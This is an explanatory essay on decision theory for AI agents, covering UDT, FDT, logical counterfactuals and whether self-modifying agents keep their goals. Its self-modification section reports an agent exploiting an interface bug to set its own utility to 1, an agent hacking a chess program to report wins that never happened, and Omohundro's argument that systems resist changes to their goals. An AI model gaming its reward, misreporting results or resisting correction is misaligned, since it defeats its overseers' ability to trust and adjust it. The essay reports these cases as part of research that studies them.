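*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai first proposed in 2009, is the rule of choosing the response you would have wanted to commit to before making any observation. A policy π assigns an action to everything the agent might observe, and an agent that follows UDT carries out the policy with the highest value of

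$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(w, \pi),$$

where w ranges over the possible worlds and P is the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it started with. The agent knows that the coin landed heads, but it doesn't use this to discard the worlds with tails, and so it pays. It does the same in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Even with $1,000,000 in plain view, it leaves the extra $1,000, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the million.

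Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a closely related theory at MIRI, called *functional decision theory* (FDT). Its followers treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor has also computed, and ask which output would lead to the best results.

### Which results count

The obvious argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer, which is known as the "Why ain't you rich?" objection to CDT. *Decision Theory FAQ* quotes Joyce's reply, which uses two characters, Rachel and Irene. Rachel takes both boxes and gets $1,000. She admits she would like to be the sort of person who finds a full box, like Irene, who takes only one. But by the time Rachel chose, $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene's better result doesn't show that she chose well, because she had better options. Similarly, people who don't chew gum are healthier on average,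 but nobody concludes that chewing is a mistake.

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price are not persuaded, and argue that if everyone knows in advance that one policy does better on average, it is rational to follow that policy. Both sides agree on how much money Rachel and Irene will make, but disagree on whether to compare Rachel's payoff with Irene's or with what Rachel would have had if she had left the $1,000 behind.

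The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point against FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a blackmailer, extremely good at predicting reactions, who threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1. You are certain never to face anything like this again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse, but a follower of FDT refuses, reasoning that blackmailers rarely bother with people who don't pay.

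For example, suppose ruin costs $1,000 and the blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, but misjudges one person in 10,000. People who would pay lose about $1 each on average, and people who would refuse lose about 10 cents. Among only those who receive a threat, payers lose $1 and refusers lose $1,000. Schwarz accepts that the average over everyone matters to an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime, but doesn't accept it as a test of which choice is rational.

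An engineer might still not choose FDT, because someone could punish agents that follow it and reward agents that follow CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the problem at hand. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT on every fair problem.

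Schwarz replies that this definition is fair only to FDT. If "depends" means that an agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better. A follower of CDT can deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome depends on what is in the closed box, which the agent cannot control by the time of the choice. People can't agree on which problems are fair until they agree on what an agent's choice can influence, which was the original dispute.

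Two further cases challenge FDT. In one of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT favoured childlessness, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. If he follows FDT, he therefore has the child and lives a worse life than a follower of CDT in the same position.

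The philosopher Will MacAskill gave a starker case in 2019. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is safe but costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will kill you. A predictor who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box, and she left a note telling you so. A follower of FDT takes the left-hand box and dies, because under a policy of taking it, the box is almost always empty and you save $100. MacAskill thinks this is plainly the wrong choice.

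Defenders of FDT have replied that you can't be sure you are the real person in such a story. You might be the version of yourself that a blackmailer or predictor is imagining, in which case refusing to pay prevents the real threat. Schwarz isn't persuaded, because he is certain that he isn't imaginary. He also suggests that blackmailers would leave CDT agents alone if the agents were built with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission.

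### Advice, design and description

Some of this disagreement arises because people want a decision theory to do different things. Many philosophers want it to advise a person based on her beliefs and options, regardless of how she came to have them. On this view, if she can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, she should take both.

A designer chooses a whole procedure, which may run several times in a single problem. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the procedure to find out what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and the agent later runs it to choose. The designer can then calculate that, with a nearly perfect predictor, a procedure that leaves the $1,000 earns about $1,000,000 on average, while one that takes both boxes earns about $1,000.

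Looking at whole procedures also shows that some agents don't fit some problems. A follower of CDT chews gum whether or not she has the gene. If she knows this about herself, then her chewing is no evidence about her genes, the statistics about chewers don't apply to her, and she cannot face the gum problem with accurate beliefs. Supporters of the design approach think it is unreasonable to mark a theory down for its performance in a situation its followers could never be in. However, David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, thought that a decision theory should also advise people who are somewhat irrational about themselves.

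But a designer still has to decide whose beliefs must be accurate. When the predictor imagines you seeing a full box, the imagined you believes the box contains a million dollars, which may be false. If only the real agent's beliefs must be accurate, this problem is allowed, and UDT's policy earns the highest average. If the imagined agent's beliefs must be accurate too, then when you see a full box, you have to consider that you may be imaginary. That gives you an ordinary reason to leave the $1,000, since your choice may be what causes the predictor to fill the real box. Under that requirement, agents that update their beliefs in the usual way can often do as well as agents that follow UDT.

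UDT also requires its followers to have the right prior, whereas followers of CDT and EDT can work from their current beliefs. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the 87,653rd digit of pi, asks for $10 if the digit is odd, and would have paid $100 if it were even. An agent whose prior gives each case a probability of one half will pay, but if the digit is odd, an agent whose prior already includes the digits of pi will give no weight to the even case and refuse. UDT doesn't specify how much arithmetic the prior should include.

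Someone else might want a theory that describes the agents that exist. Observers recognize an animal as one agent partly because so much of it serves shared purposes. A chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, for example, and its heart keeps its blood moving. By that standard, a person who hopes before the toss that she will pay, and refuses afterwards, is working against herself. This seems to favour UDT. But she may care only about what happens in the world she turns out to live in. If so, after heads she no longer cares what would have happened after tails, and refusing conflicts with nothing she wants.

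### What UDT leaves open

Wei Dai has since become less sure of the theory. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven new problems raised by this work, and suggests that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as a source of such problems rather than as a clear advance.

One of them uses the argument about riches against UDT. Imagine a large population in which nine in ten agents follow UDT and the rest follow CDT. Nobody can tell which are which. They meet at random to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before.

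The UDT agents all reason alike, so each is in effect choosing for all of them. If they cooperate, each gets 2 with a UDT partner and 0 with a CDT partner, for an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. If they defect, everyone gets 1, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect, since their choice has no effect on their partner's. Each gets 3 with a UDT partner and 1 with a CDT partner, for an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

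CDT agents get exactly 1 more than UDT agents in any mixture where the UDT agents cooperate. If more successful agents have more descendants, the share of CDT agents grows. Once it passes one half, cooperating would earn the UDT agents less than 1 each, so they defect too. Everyone then gets 1, whereas each agent in a population of only UDT agents would have got 2. A CDT agent can now ask the UDT agents why they aren't rich. They can reply that defecting would have left them even worse off, since the others like them would have defected too, which is much the same answer Rachel gave Irene.

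Another puzzle concerns self-interest. Suppose someone will copy you tonight, and each copy will wake up next to a button that gives whoever presses it $100 and costs the other copy $200. Tonight you want neither copy to press the button, but tomorrow a copy that cares about itself will want to press it. UDT avoids this conflict because its utility function rates whole worlds and doesn't single out anyone as "me". But people do seem to care about themselves in particular, and UDT gives them no guidance on how to handle that self-interest.

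Similar questions arise about observers who don't know which observer they are. Suppose a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Philosophers dispute whether she should give heads a probability of one half or one third when she wakes. An agent that follows UDT doesn't need to settle this, only to know whether a bet it makes twice matters twice as much. Wei Dai wonders whether this approach is right and, if it is, where the agent's preferences about how much each bet matters would come from.

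Agents that can predict each other may also race to make commitments. When two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, the one who is known to be unable to swerve gets through. An agent might therefore want to commit before it has thought about what the other will do, and if both do this they crash. "Before" can refer to the order in which the agents work things out, regardless of when they do so. Wei Dai finds it unclear how an agent could be updateless about its own reasoning. In general, game theory is more confusing for agents that follow UDT than for those that follow CDT.

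Updateless decision theory (UDT) is also harder for people to apply, because it assumes that an agent can read its own source code. A program might be able to prove that another program will choose as it does, but a person can't prove this about a stranger who seems to think similarly. The last item on Wei Dai's list is how to define what would follow if a computation had a different output. Any version of UDT needs such a definition.

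### One answer, several, or none

One of these theories could still be correct, with many people mistaken about some of the cases. Most participants argue as if this were true. But Schwarz concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their view of blackmail from premises that both sides accept. Poor results may not settle the question either. Fullhart, in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that philosophers are wrong to reject a theory just because following it leads to avoidable outcomes that are bad by the theory's own standards. If he is right, losing in Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, and losing to the CDT minority doesn't refute UDT.

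MacAskill prefers to ask separately which act is best and which policy is best. A supporter of CDT can judge both by their effects, and the best policy may sometimes call for an act that isn't the best one available. This removes much of the conflict. For example, Schwarz notes that nobody disputes that you should bind yourself to taking one box if you get the chance before the prediction. You would then be carrying out a plan, with no decision left to make.

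That doesn't settle what a person who never bound herself should do. UDT's defenders think she too should leave the $1,000, even when she can see that the box is full. EDT and CDT also disagree about a single act by one person with one set of beliefs, so the distinction between acts and policies can't reconcile them.

The remaining question may be ill-posed, like asking for the number after 1, 2, 4. Asking which choice is rational leaves open whether to hold the contents of the box fixed, and each proposed way of scoring the answers assumes one or the other. The failure to find a neutral way of scoring them is only modest evidence that none exists, since philosophers may still find an argument that all sides accept.

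Anyone building an agent can still make progress by specifying which problems it will meet, what prior it has and which cases to average over. Losing 10 cents is better than losing $1 for someone designing agents that will live among good blackmailers, but someone who has already received the threat is choosing between losing $1 and losing $1,000. Schwarz and his opponents can agree on these amounts and still disagree about whether to pay.

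## What does "if I had chosen otherwise" mean when the choice is a computation?

Everyone in that dispute compares what would happen if the agent paid with what would happen if it refused. When the agent is a known program, one of these cases is impossible. If the program outputs "pay" in a given situation, that is a mathematical fact, and asking what would have happened if it had refused is like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had given a different output.

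Classical logic can't distinguish good logical counterfactuals from bad ones. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. "If 2 + 2 = 5, then pigs fly" is true, and so is "if 2 + 2 = 5, then pigs don't fly". Yet some claims about impossible situations seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example that the internet's encryption would fail if P equalled NP. That claim would still seem right if someone proved that P does not equal NP.

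Probability theory has a similar gap. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If the agent is certain that it won't take an action, the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0, which is undefined.

Causal decision theory (CDT) avoids the contradiction by cutting the action off from its causes. In the version based on Judea Pearl's causal graphs, where arrows run from causes to effects, one evaluates an action by erasing the arrows that lead into it, setting the action by hand and calculating the effects. But Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an exact description of the world contains transistors and no single point labelled "the agent's action". Somebody has to decide where to cut, and the cut may discard something important, such as the fact that one action takes so much computation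 that the machine overheats. The method also changes only one copy of the agent. If the same program is playing both sides of a prisoner's dilemma, CDT allows for one copy defecting while the other cooperates, which can't happen.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that uses ordinary "if" sentences can go wrong in even the easiest decision. Suppose it may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules, and Demski and Garrabrant give it this program:

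1. Search for a long time for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y".
2. On finding such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. If the search finds none, take the $10.

The search may succeed even though the $5 bill is worth less. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

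1. Suppose S has a proof that is short enough for the search to find.
2. The agent then finds it, or another proof that favours the $5, and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, like any "if" sentence with a false condition.
5. So if S has such a proof, S is true.

The agent's proof system can carry out these steps using the code. Löb's theorem turns a proof of "if S is provable, then S" into a proof of S, so the system can also prove S. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

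The agent won't take the $10, so the statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true in the logician's sense. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of it *spurious*. Further thought won't correct the error, because every sentence the agent has proved is true.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is slightly rigged, because it needs a proof to take the $5 and takes the $10 by default. A less biased agent could search for any proof about the value of both bills, shortest first, and take whichever bill the proof shows to be worth more. It would soon find the straightforward proof that each bill is worth its face value. However, the post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, shows that this agent can fail if the world runs a long calculation before it hands over the $10. The straightforward proof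 has to include the whole calculation. A spurious proof can leave it out and may be much shorter, in which case the agent finds it first. The post also describes an agent that accepts valid proofs from a separate search program. Such a program can lead the agent to take the wrong bill by selecting which valid proof to supply.

### Starting with the best outcome

Searching in a better order solves the problem in simple worlds. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether there is a proof that some action leads to it, and it takes the first action that has such a proof.

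In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first looks for an action that provably gets it $10. Suppose it checks the $5 bill first. It can prove "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $10" only by proving that it won't take the $5. But if such a proof existed, the agent would find it and take the $5, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof. The agent moves on to the $10 bill, proves that taking it yields $10, and takes it.

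Vladimir Nesov's *chicken rule* works in a similar way. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. A sound system never contains such a proof, so the agent can never prove in advance what it will do. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied agents that know the order of their own search, in worlds where the payoff depends only on the action and every true payoff has a proof. Such an agent can be sure of getting the best payoff only if it uses the chicken rule or begins each search with the highest possible payoff.

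Both methods need an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent playing chicken seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The search from best to worst can also give wrong answers when the agent uses it to judge other programs. Suppose a program always picks the lowest of three payoffs, 1, 2 and 3. There is a proof that it won't pick the 2, and therefore a proof that it would get 3 if it did. If the search checks the 2 first, it returns the 2 as the program's best choice.

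### The troll at the bridge

The *Troll Bridge* problem exploits an agent's inability to prove that its own logic is consistent. The agent gets $10 for crossing a bridge safely and $5 for staying on this side. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. Here, "a bad reason" means that Peano arithmetic, which the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent. The agent crosses if there is a proof that crossing pays $10, and otherwise stays.

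Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so the bridge is safe. But *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which sets out the problem without the troll, shows that Peano arithmetic proves the opposite about a crossing agent:

1. Suppose the agent crosses. Its code then implies that there is a proof that crossing pays $10.
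2. Peano arithmetic can check that proof and the code, so it proves that the agent crosses and gets $10.
3. Crossing pays $10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

The agent can therefore prove that if it crosses, the bridge blows up, so it doesn't cross. Staying is understandable for an agent that acts only on proof, since it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. Its certainty that the bridge would have blown up is stranger, because crossing a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent. According to the post, the argument runs "causally backwards", from the action to the proof search that would have caused it. A chess player would make a similar mistake if she saw a queen sacrifice that forces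 checkmate but rejected it because only bad players sacrifice their queens and bad players bungle checkmates.

Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate real counterfactuals from spurious ones. If the proof that an action leads to one result is much shorter than any proof that it leads to the opposite, the first result would be the real one. The bridge is a counterexample. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters, the length of the proof that crossing leads to disaster grows only as the logarithm of n, while any proof that crossing pays $10 must be longer than n characters, or the agent would have found it and crossed.

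An agent that weighs probabilities can also refuse to cross, even though it could accept a small risk that arithmetic is inconsistent. Consider an agent that is certain of whatever it can prove and follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would rate crossing below staying. It could then cross only because of the chicken rule, so crossing would lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing leads to an explosion, so the agent stays.

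This agent is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, so it would stay even if the explosion left it only a cent worse off than staying. The chicken rule protected the agent from spurious proofs, but it also gave the troll a behavior to punish.

Some researchers think the agent's reasoning is sound. Anyone who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. But the conclusion an observer should draw from an action may be the wrong one for the agent to use in choosing it. A commenter on *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* illustrates the difference with two sentences about Lee Harvey Oswald. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is true because Kennedy was killed. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else would have" is true only if a second assassin was ready.

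### Learning from random choices

A little uncertainty about the agent's hardware removes the 0/0 but may create a worse problem. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it takes the right path, its circuits are probably damaged and many other things will go badly. So it keeps taking the left path, even if the right path is better for an undamaged agent.

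*Epsilon-exploration* makes the agent choose at random on a small fraction of occasions, so that it gets real experience of each action and learns that the $10 bill is worth $10. But some actions are too dangerous to try even once. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Random choices can also have different results from deliberate ones. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The agent might benefit from stealing on the rare occasions when it explores by acting at random, because the interviewer can't foresee the theft or doesn't think a one-off is worth punishing. An agent that learned from this to steal as a policy would not get the job.

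The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and also receives a large reward, say $1,000, if a predictor expected it to take the $5. The predictor knows no more than the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore, and its prediction stays the same when the agent does. In those cases, taking the $10 earns the agent $5 more than taking the $5. The agent learns to take the $10, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with $10 when it could have had $1,005.

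*An environment for studying counterfactuals* proposes *early exploration*, in which the agent decides when to explore at an early stage of its reasoning, when it is less informed. A predictor can then foresee the exploration and respond to it. But the agent may also be able to foresee it later in its reasoning, which exploration was supposed to prevent.

Another repair is to treat conditional probability as basic, as the philosopher Alan Hájek has advocated, instead of defining it as a ratio. An agent can then expect $10 given that it takes the $10 bill, even if it is certain that it won't. In the discussion of *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, one researcher claims that such an agent can avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. But almost nothing constrains these probabilities when the condition is false, so the agent could just as well expect $0 from taking the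 bill.

### Two obstacles for logical inductors

A logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences described earlier, seems a natural source of logical counterfactuals because it gives sensible probabilities to claims nobody has proved yet. But its inventors' paper *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about impossible situations. Garrabrant described two obstacles in the post on logical inductor decision theory.

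His first is that nobody observes the results of untaken actions. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and takes the bill with the higher expected payoff at market prices. One trader starts with most of the money and makes two bets, each void if the agent doesn't take the bill in question. It bets that taking the $5 will pay $5 and that taking the $10 will pay $0. These bets set the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The trader is right about the $5 and its other bet is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The market meets every condition for a logical inductor, but the agent takes the wrong bill forever.

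A reply to the post points out a fix for this case. The payoffs are easy to prove, so the inductor could immediately give proved statements a probability of 1. The obstacle remains when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience.

The second obstacle is that nobody knows how to make such an agent *updateless* about computations, as a follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) is about observations. Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show the value of being updateless. Alice is equally likely to get a high or a low card, and may show it to Bob. Bob states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never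 shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses only 25 cents.

In Garrabrant's version, the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1. A predictor that is otherwise much more powerful than the agent assigns the two values equal probability. The agent keeps the bill it takes. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor predicts that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. With a reward of $1,000, the best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, for an average of $507.50. But when the bit is 0, the agent can't get the reward, so it takes the $10. When the bit is 1, it can't change what it would have done had the bit been 0, so it takes the $10 again and averages $10.

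An agent with an ordinary prior could go back to the probabilities it had before learning the bit and choose a policy for both values of the bit, but a logical inductor has no such prior. Its early prices are poor guesses that it has since improved by thinking, and nobody knows how to ignore the bit while keeping those improvements. An agent that foresaw the problem would want to replace its own decision rule before learning the bit, which Garrabrant considers a bad sign for any decision theory.

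### Is there anything to get right?

A sceptic can say that these repairs keep failing because logical counterfactuals don't exist. No world contains this very program with a different output, so there are no facts for a theory to match. On this view, the problem is ill-posed until someone decides which properties the counterfactuals should have, and mathematics alone can't settle that. Soares and Fallenstein doubted whether their questions about broken laws of logic were meaningful. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* goes further and argues that no complete account is possible, because anyone who reasons long enough about an incoherent world will reach a contradiction.

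The post considers two replacements. The first is to accept that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the agent is still unsure what it will do, it can reason with ordinary "if" sentences, which become trivial once it knows. But this brings back spurious proofs, and two agents with different knowledge may disagree about whether a third chose well. The second, which the post favors, is to say that if the agent had acted differently, its source code would have been different too. This involves no contradiction. A robot that considers turning right imagines having been built with different code, perhaps by programmers with different plans.

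One objection in the discussion is that such a world may differ from ours in irrelevant ways. Suppose the left path has always paid $10 and the right path $5. The program might be likely to go right only in a world where going right pays $100. The agent would then go right in our world and get $5. The post's author replies that it would be stranger still for a program that always picks the best option to pick the worse one. That may be so, but an agent that relies on the less strange world can still choose badly in ours.

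Someone who accepts the sceptic's point can still hope for a solution, because any rule that leads to good choices would do. A person who imagines taking the $5 may think "I'd have to be blind", which is an absurd prediction, but still takes the $10. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) takes this approach and judges agents by how they test and follow hypotheses that promise rewards. An agent that meets its standard will test a hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises $10, and the hypothesis will pass, whatever the agent believed beforehand. But these tests are a form of exploration, so the agent has to take some bad actions to learn that they are bad.

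A solution also has to define "good choices" by specifying the problems on which it should do well. No program can get the best result in every problem, because someone can always design a problem to punish that particular program, and nobody would hold such a failure against it. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a superintelligent system could have lasting weaknesses that matter only in unusual situations. For problems where the payoff depends only on the action and is provable, the chicken rule already makes good choices in theory.

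The agent's performance in Troll Bridge is harder to judge. A program that crosses without reasoning gets $10, so the careful agent did badly by comparison. A designer can make this comparison because she can install either program. The agent at the bridge has that choice only if it can rewrite itself, and it would then have to work out what would happen under each rewrite.

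## Can an agent be guaranteed to keep its goals when it can change itself?

An agent that can rewrite its own code can change its goals as well as its decision rule. For a program built to win chess games, removing that goal from its code might be easier than winning.

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals from change, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Suppose an agent wants trees planted, and considers a rewrite that would make it want car parks instead. It has to decide before the rewrite, so it judges the result by the number of trees. The rewritten agent would rate a world full of car parks highly, but that rating doesn't affect the decision.

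### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and showed that it depends on how the agent values its future. At every step in the paper's model, the agent chooses an action in the world and any utility function, or any whole policy, to use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by a constant factor γ, such as 0.9, for each step it lies in the future.

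Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it types the command depends on which of three kinds of agent it is.

| Agent | Scores future steps with | Expects later actions to come from | Response to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy or a later one (the result is the same) | Types the command |
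| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy, whatever it rewrites | Has no preference |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Whatever policy it will have then | Plays on |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every future step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9, which is the highest score any plan can reach. The ignorant agent thinks a rewrite won't affect its later actions, so it rates all rewrites equally and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would win fewer games after the change, and it cares about winning games when it decides.

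Under the theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by that function. An agent that has chosen well so far might consider a new policy that would choose badly after some possible next observation. Keeping the original policy would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, keeping the original policy has a strictly higher expected utility. An optimal agent therefore rejects the new policy, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

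In 2012 Bill Hibbard proved only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is also true for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, since they are defined to maximize the right thing. The work is useful because it identifies which definitions fail.

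*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the result: the agent evaluates future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how a rewrite will affect its later policy, and the utility function does not itself favour rewrites. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's rewrites can't affect what it observes. This excludes cases such as a donor who will plant a million trees if the agent agrees to stop caring about trees. An agent whose goal is to have more trees should accept that offer, even though it would lose the goal by doing so.

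The theorem doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. A realistic chess agent won't change its utility function, but it might hack the chess program to report wins that never happened.

The agent must also choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) applies the same model to agents that don't. If γ is 0.9, everything after the 88th step has a total value of less than 0.001 when judged from the start. An agent that settles for any plan within 0.001 of the best could therefore install a successor that chooses perfectly for 88 steps and does nothing useful after that.

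### When properties tile

An agent might change more than its goals. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) asks when an agent would keep its whole way of making decisions. The paper divides an agent into moments, each of which makes a single decision. An earlier moment *trusts* a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one when given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to any modification that could remove those properties. The term comes from the way one tile repeats across a floor.

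Earlier work on tiling studied agents that act on proofs, which face the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities, but he did not prove that any agent tiles. Demski and colleagues proved tiling for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

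Their simplest theorem concerns *UDT 1.1*, which chooses a complete policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. A robot might, for example, be able to solder its own circuits so that it will respond in a fixed way to some later situation. It might also be able to pretend to solder them, in a way that no observer could tell from the real thing. For any policy that includes soldering, there is then another policy that includes the pretence instead and directly specifies the response that the soldering would have forced. This second policy leads to the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

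Demski and colleagues then assume *Policy Fairness*, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. The two policies are therefore equally good. For every policy that modifies the agent, there is an equally good one that doesn't, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary because the environment could otherwise punish agents for tiling. Yudkowsky and Soares restricted their comparison of decision theories to fair problems for a similar reason.

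Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying. The agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. A powerful agent can't realistically work this way, because it would have to think through every situation in advance. They want a result that respects Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle*, under which the earlier agent must be able to trust the later one without predicting exactly what it will do.

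### One response at a time

Wei Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, is closer to this. An agent using it considers only the observation it has just made and picks the response with the highest expected utility under its prior. The agent can remain unsure how it will respond to other observations.

This can make it hard for an agent to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, and may do so both times. The agent would gain by rewiring itself to follow UDT 1.1.

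To rule out such cases, Demski and colleagues first assume *Policy Coordination*, the condition that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in it must also look at least as good as the agent's own response. Suppose the agent strictly prefers to solder its circuits. Policy Fairness implies that the version of its policy that only pretends to solder is equally good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that pretending must look at least as good as soldering, which contradicts the agent's strict preference.

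That proof is valid but explains little, because the agent trusts itself only by assumption. Demski and colleagues call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. In their third theorem, they try to derive this trust from the agent's reasoning about its own decision procedure. Suppose the robot is considering on Monday whether to solder in the response "take the motorway" for Tuesday.

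1. *Limited Self-Modification* is the assumption that soldering fixes one response to one other observation, and can't force the robot to do any further soldering.
2. By *Fine-Grained Fairness*, soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, given that the robot will take the motorway on Tuesday anyway.
3. That can't be worth more than the best possible pair of choices, consisting of something other than soldering on Monday and some response on Tuesday.
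4. *Faith in Joint Argmax* concerns how the robot describes Tuesday's response. The robot must expect at least as much from "whichever response belongs to the best pair" as it does from that response described by name.
5. By *Action Coordination*, the robot is certain that this response is also the one that will look best when it considers Tuesday alone.
6. By *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*, it is certain that on Tuesday it will take whatever looks best. Supposing that it will do so therefore changes none of its expectations, and the supposition can go.

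This leaves the value of the best Monday action that doesn't alter the circuits. Soldering is worth no more than that, so the robot has no reason to do it. The robot reaches this conclusion without knowing which road it will take on Tuesday.

### Knowing a choice's value in advance

The argument depends heavily on Faith in Joint Argmax, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

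Suppose the robot rates the motorway at 10 and the back road at 5, but hasn't yet worked out which one its own rule will select. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the rule will select the back road, and learning the result wouldn't change either rating. Leaving the choice to the rule is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. Hard-wiring itself to take the motorway is worth 10, so the robot does that instead.

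A logically omniscient robot would never have this doubt, because it would know every consequence of its own ratings. But it would also know which road it was going to take, so it wouldn't need to trust its future choice. The theorem requires a robot that doesn't know its future choice but estimates the value of that choice as well as if it did. The theorem also depends heavily on Action Coordination, an assumption that excludes cases like the two buttons. And the proof uses expectations about the robot's own expectations, which can lead to contradictions like the one caused by the sentence G.

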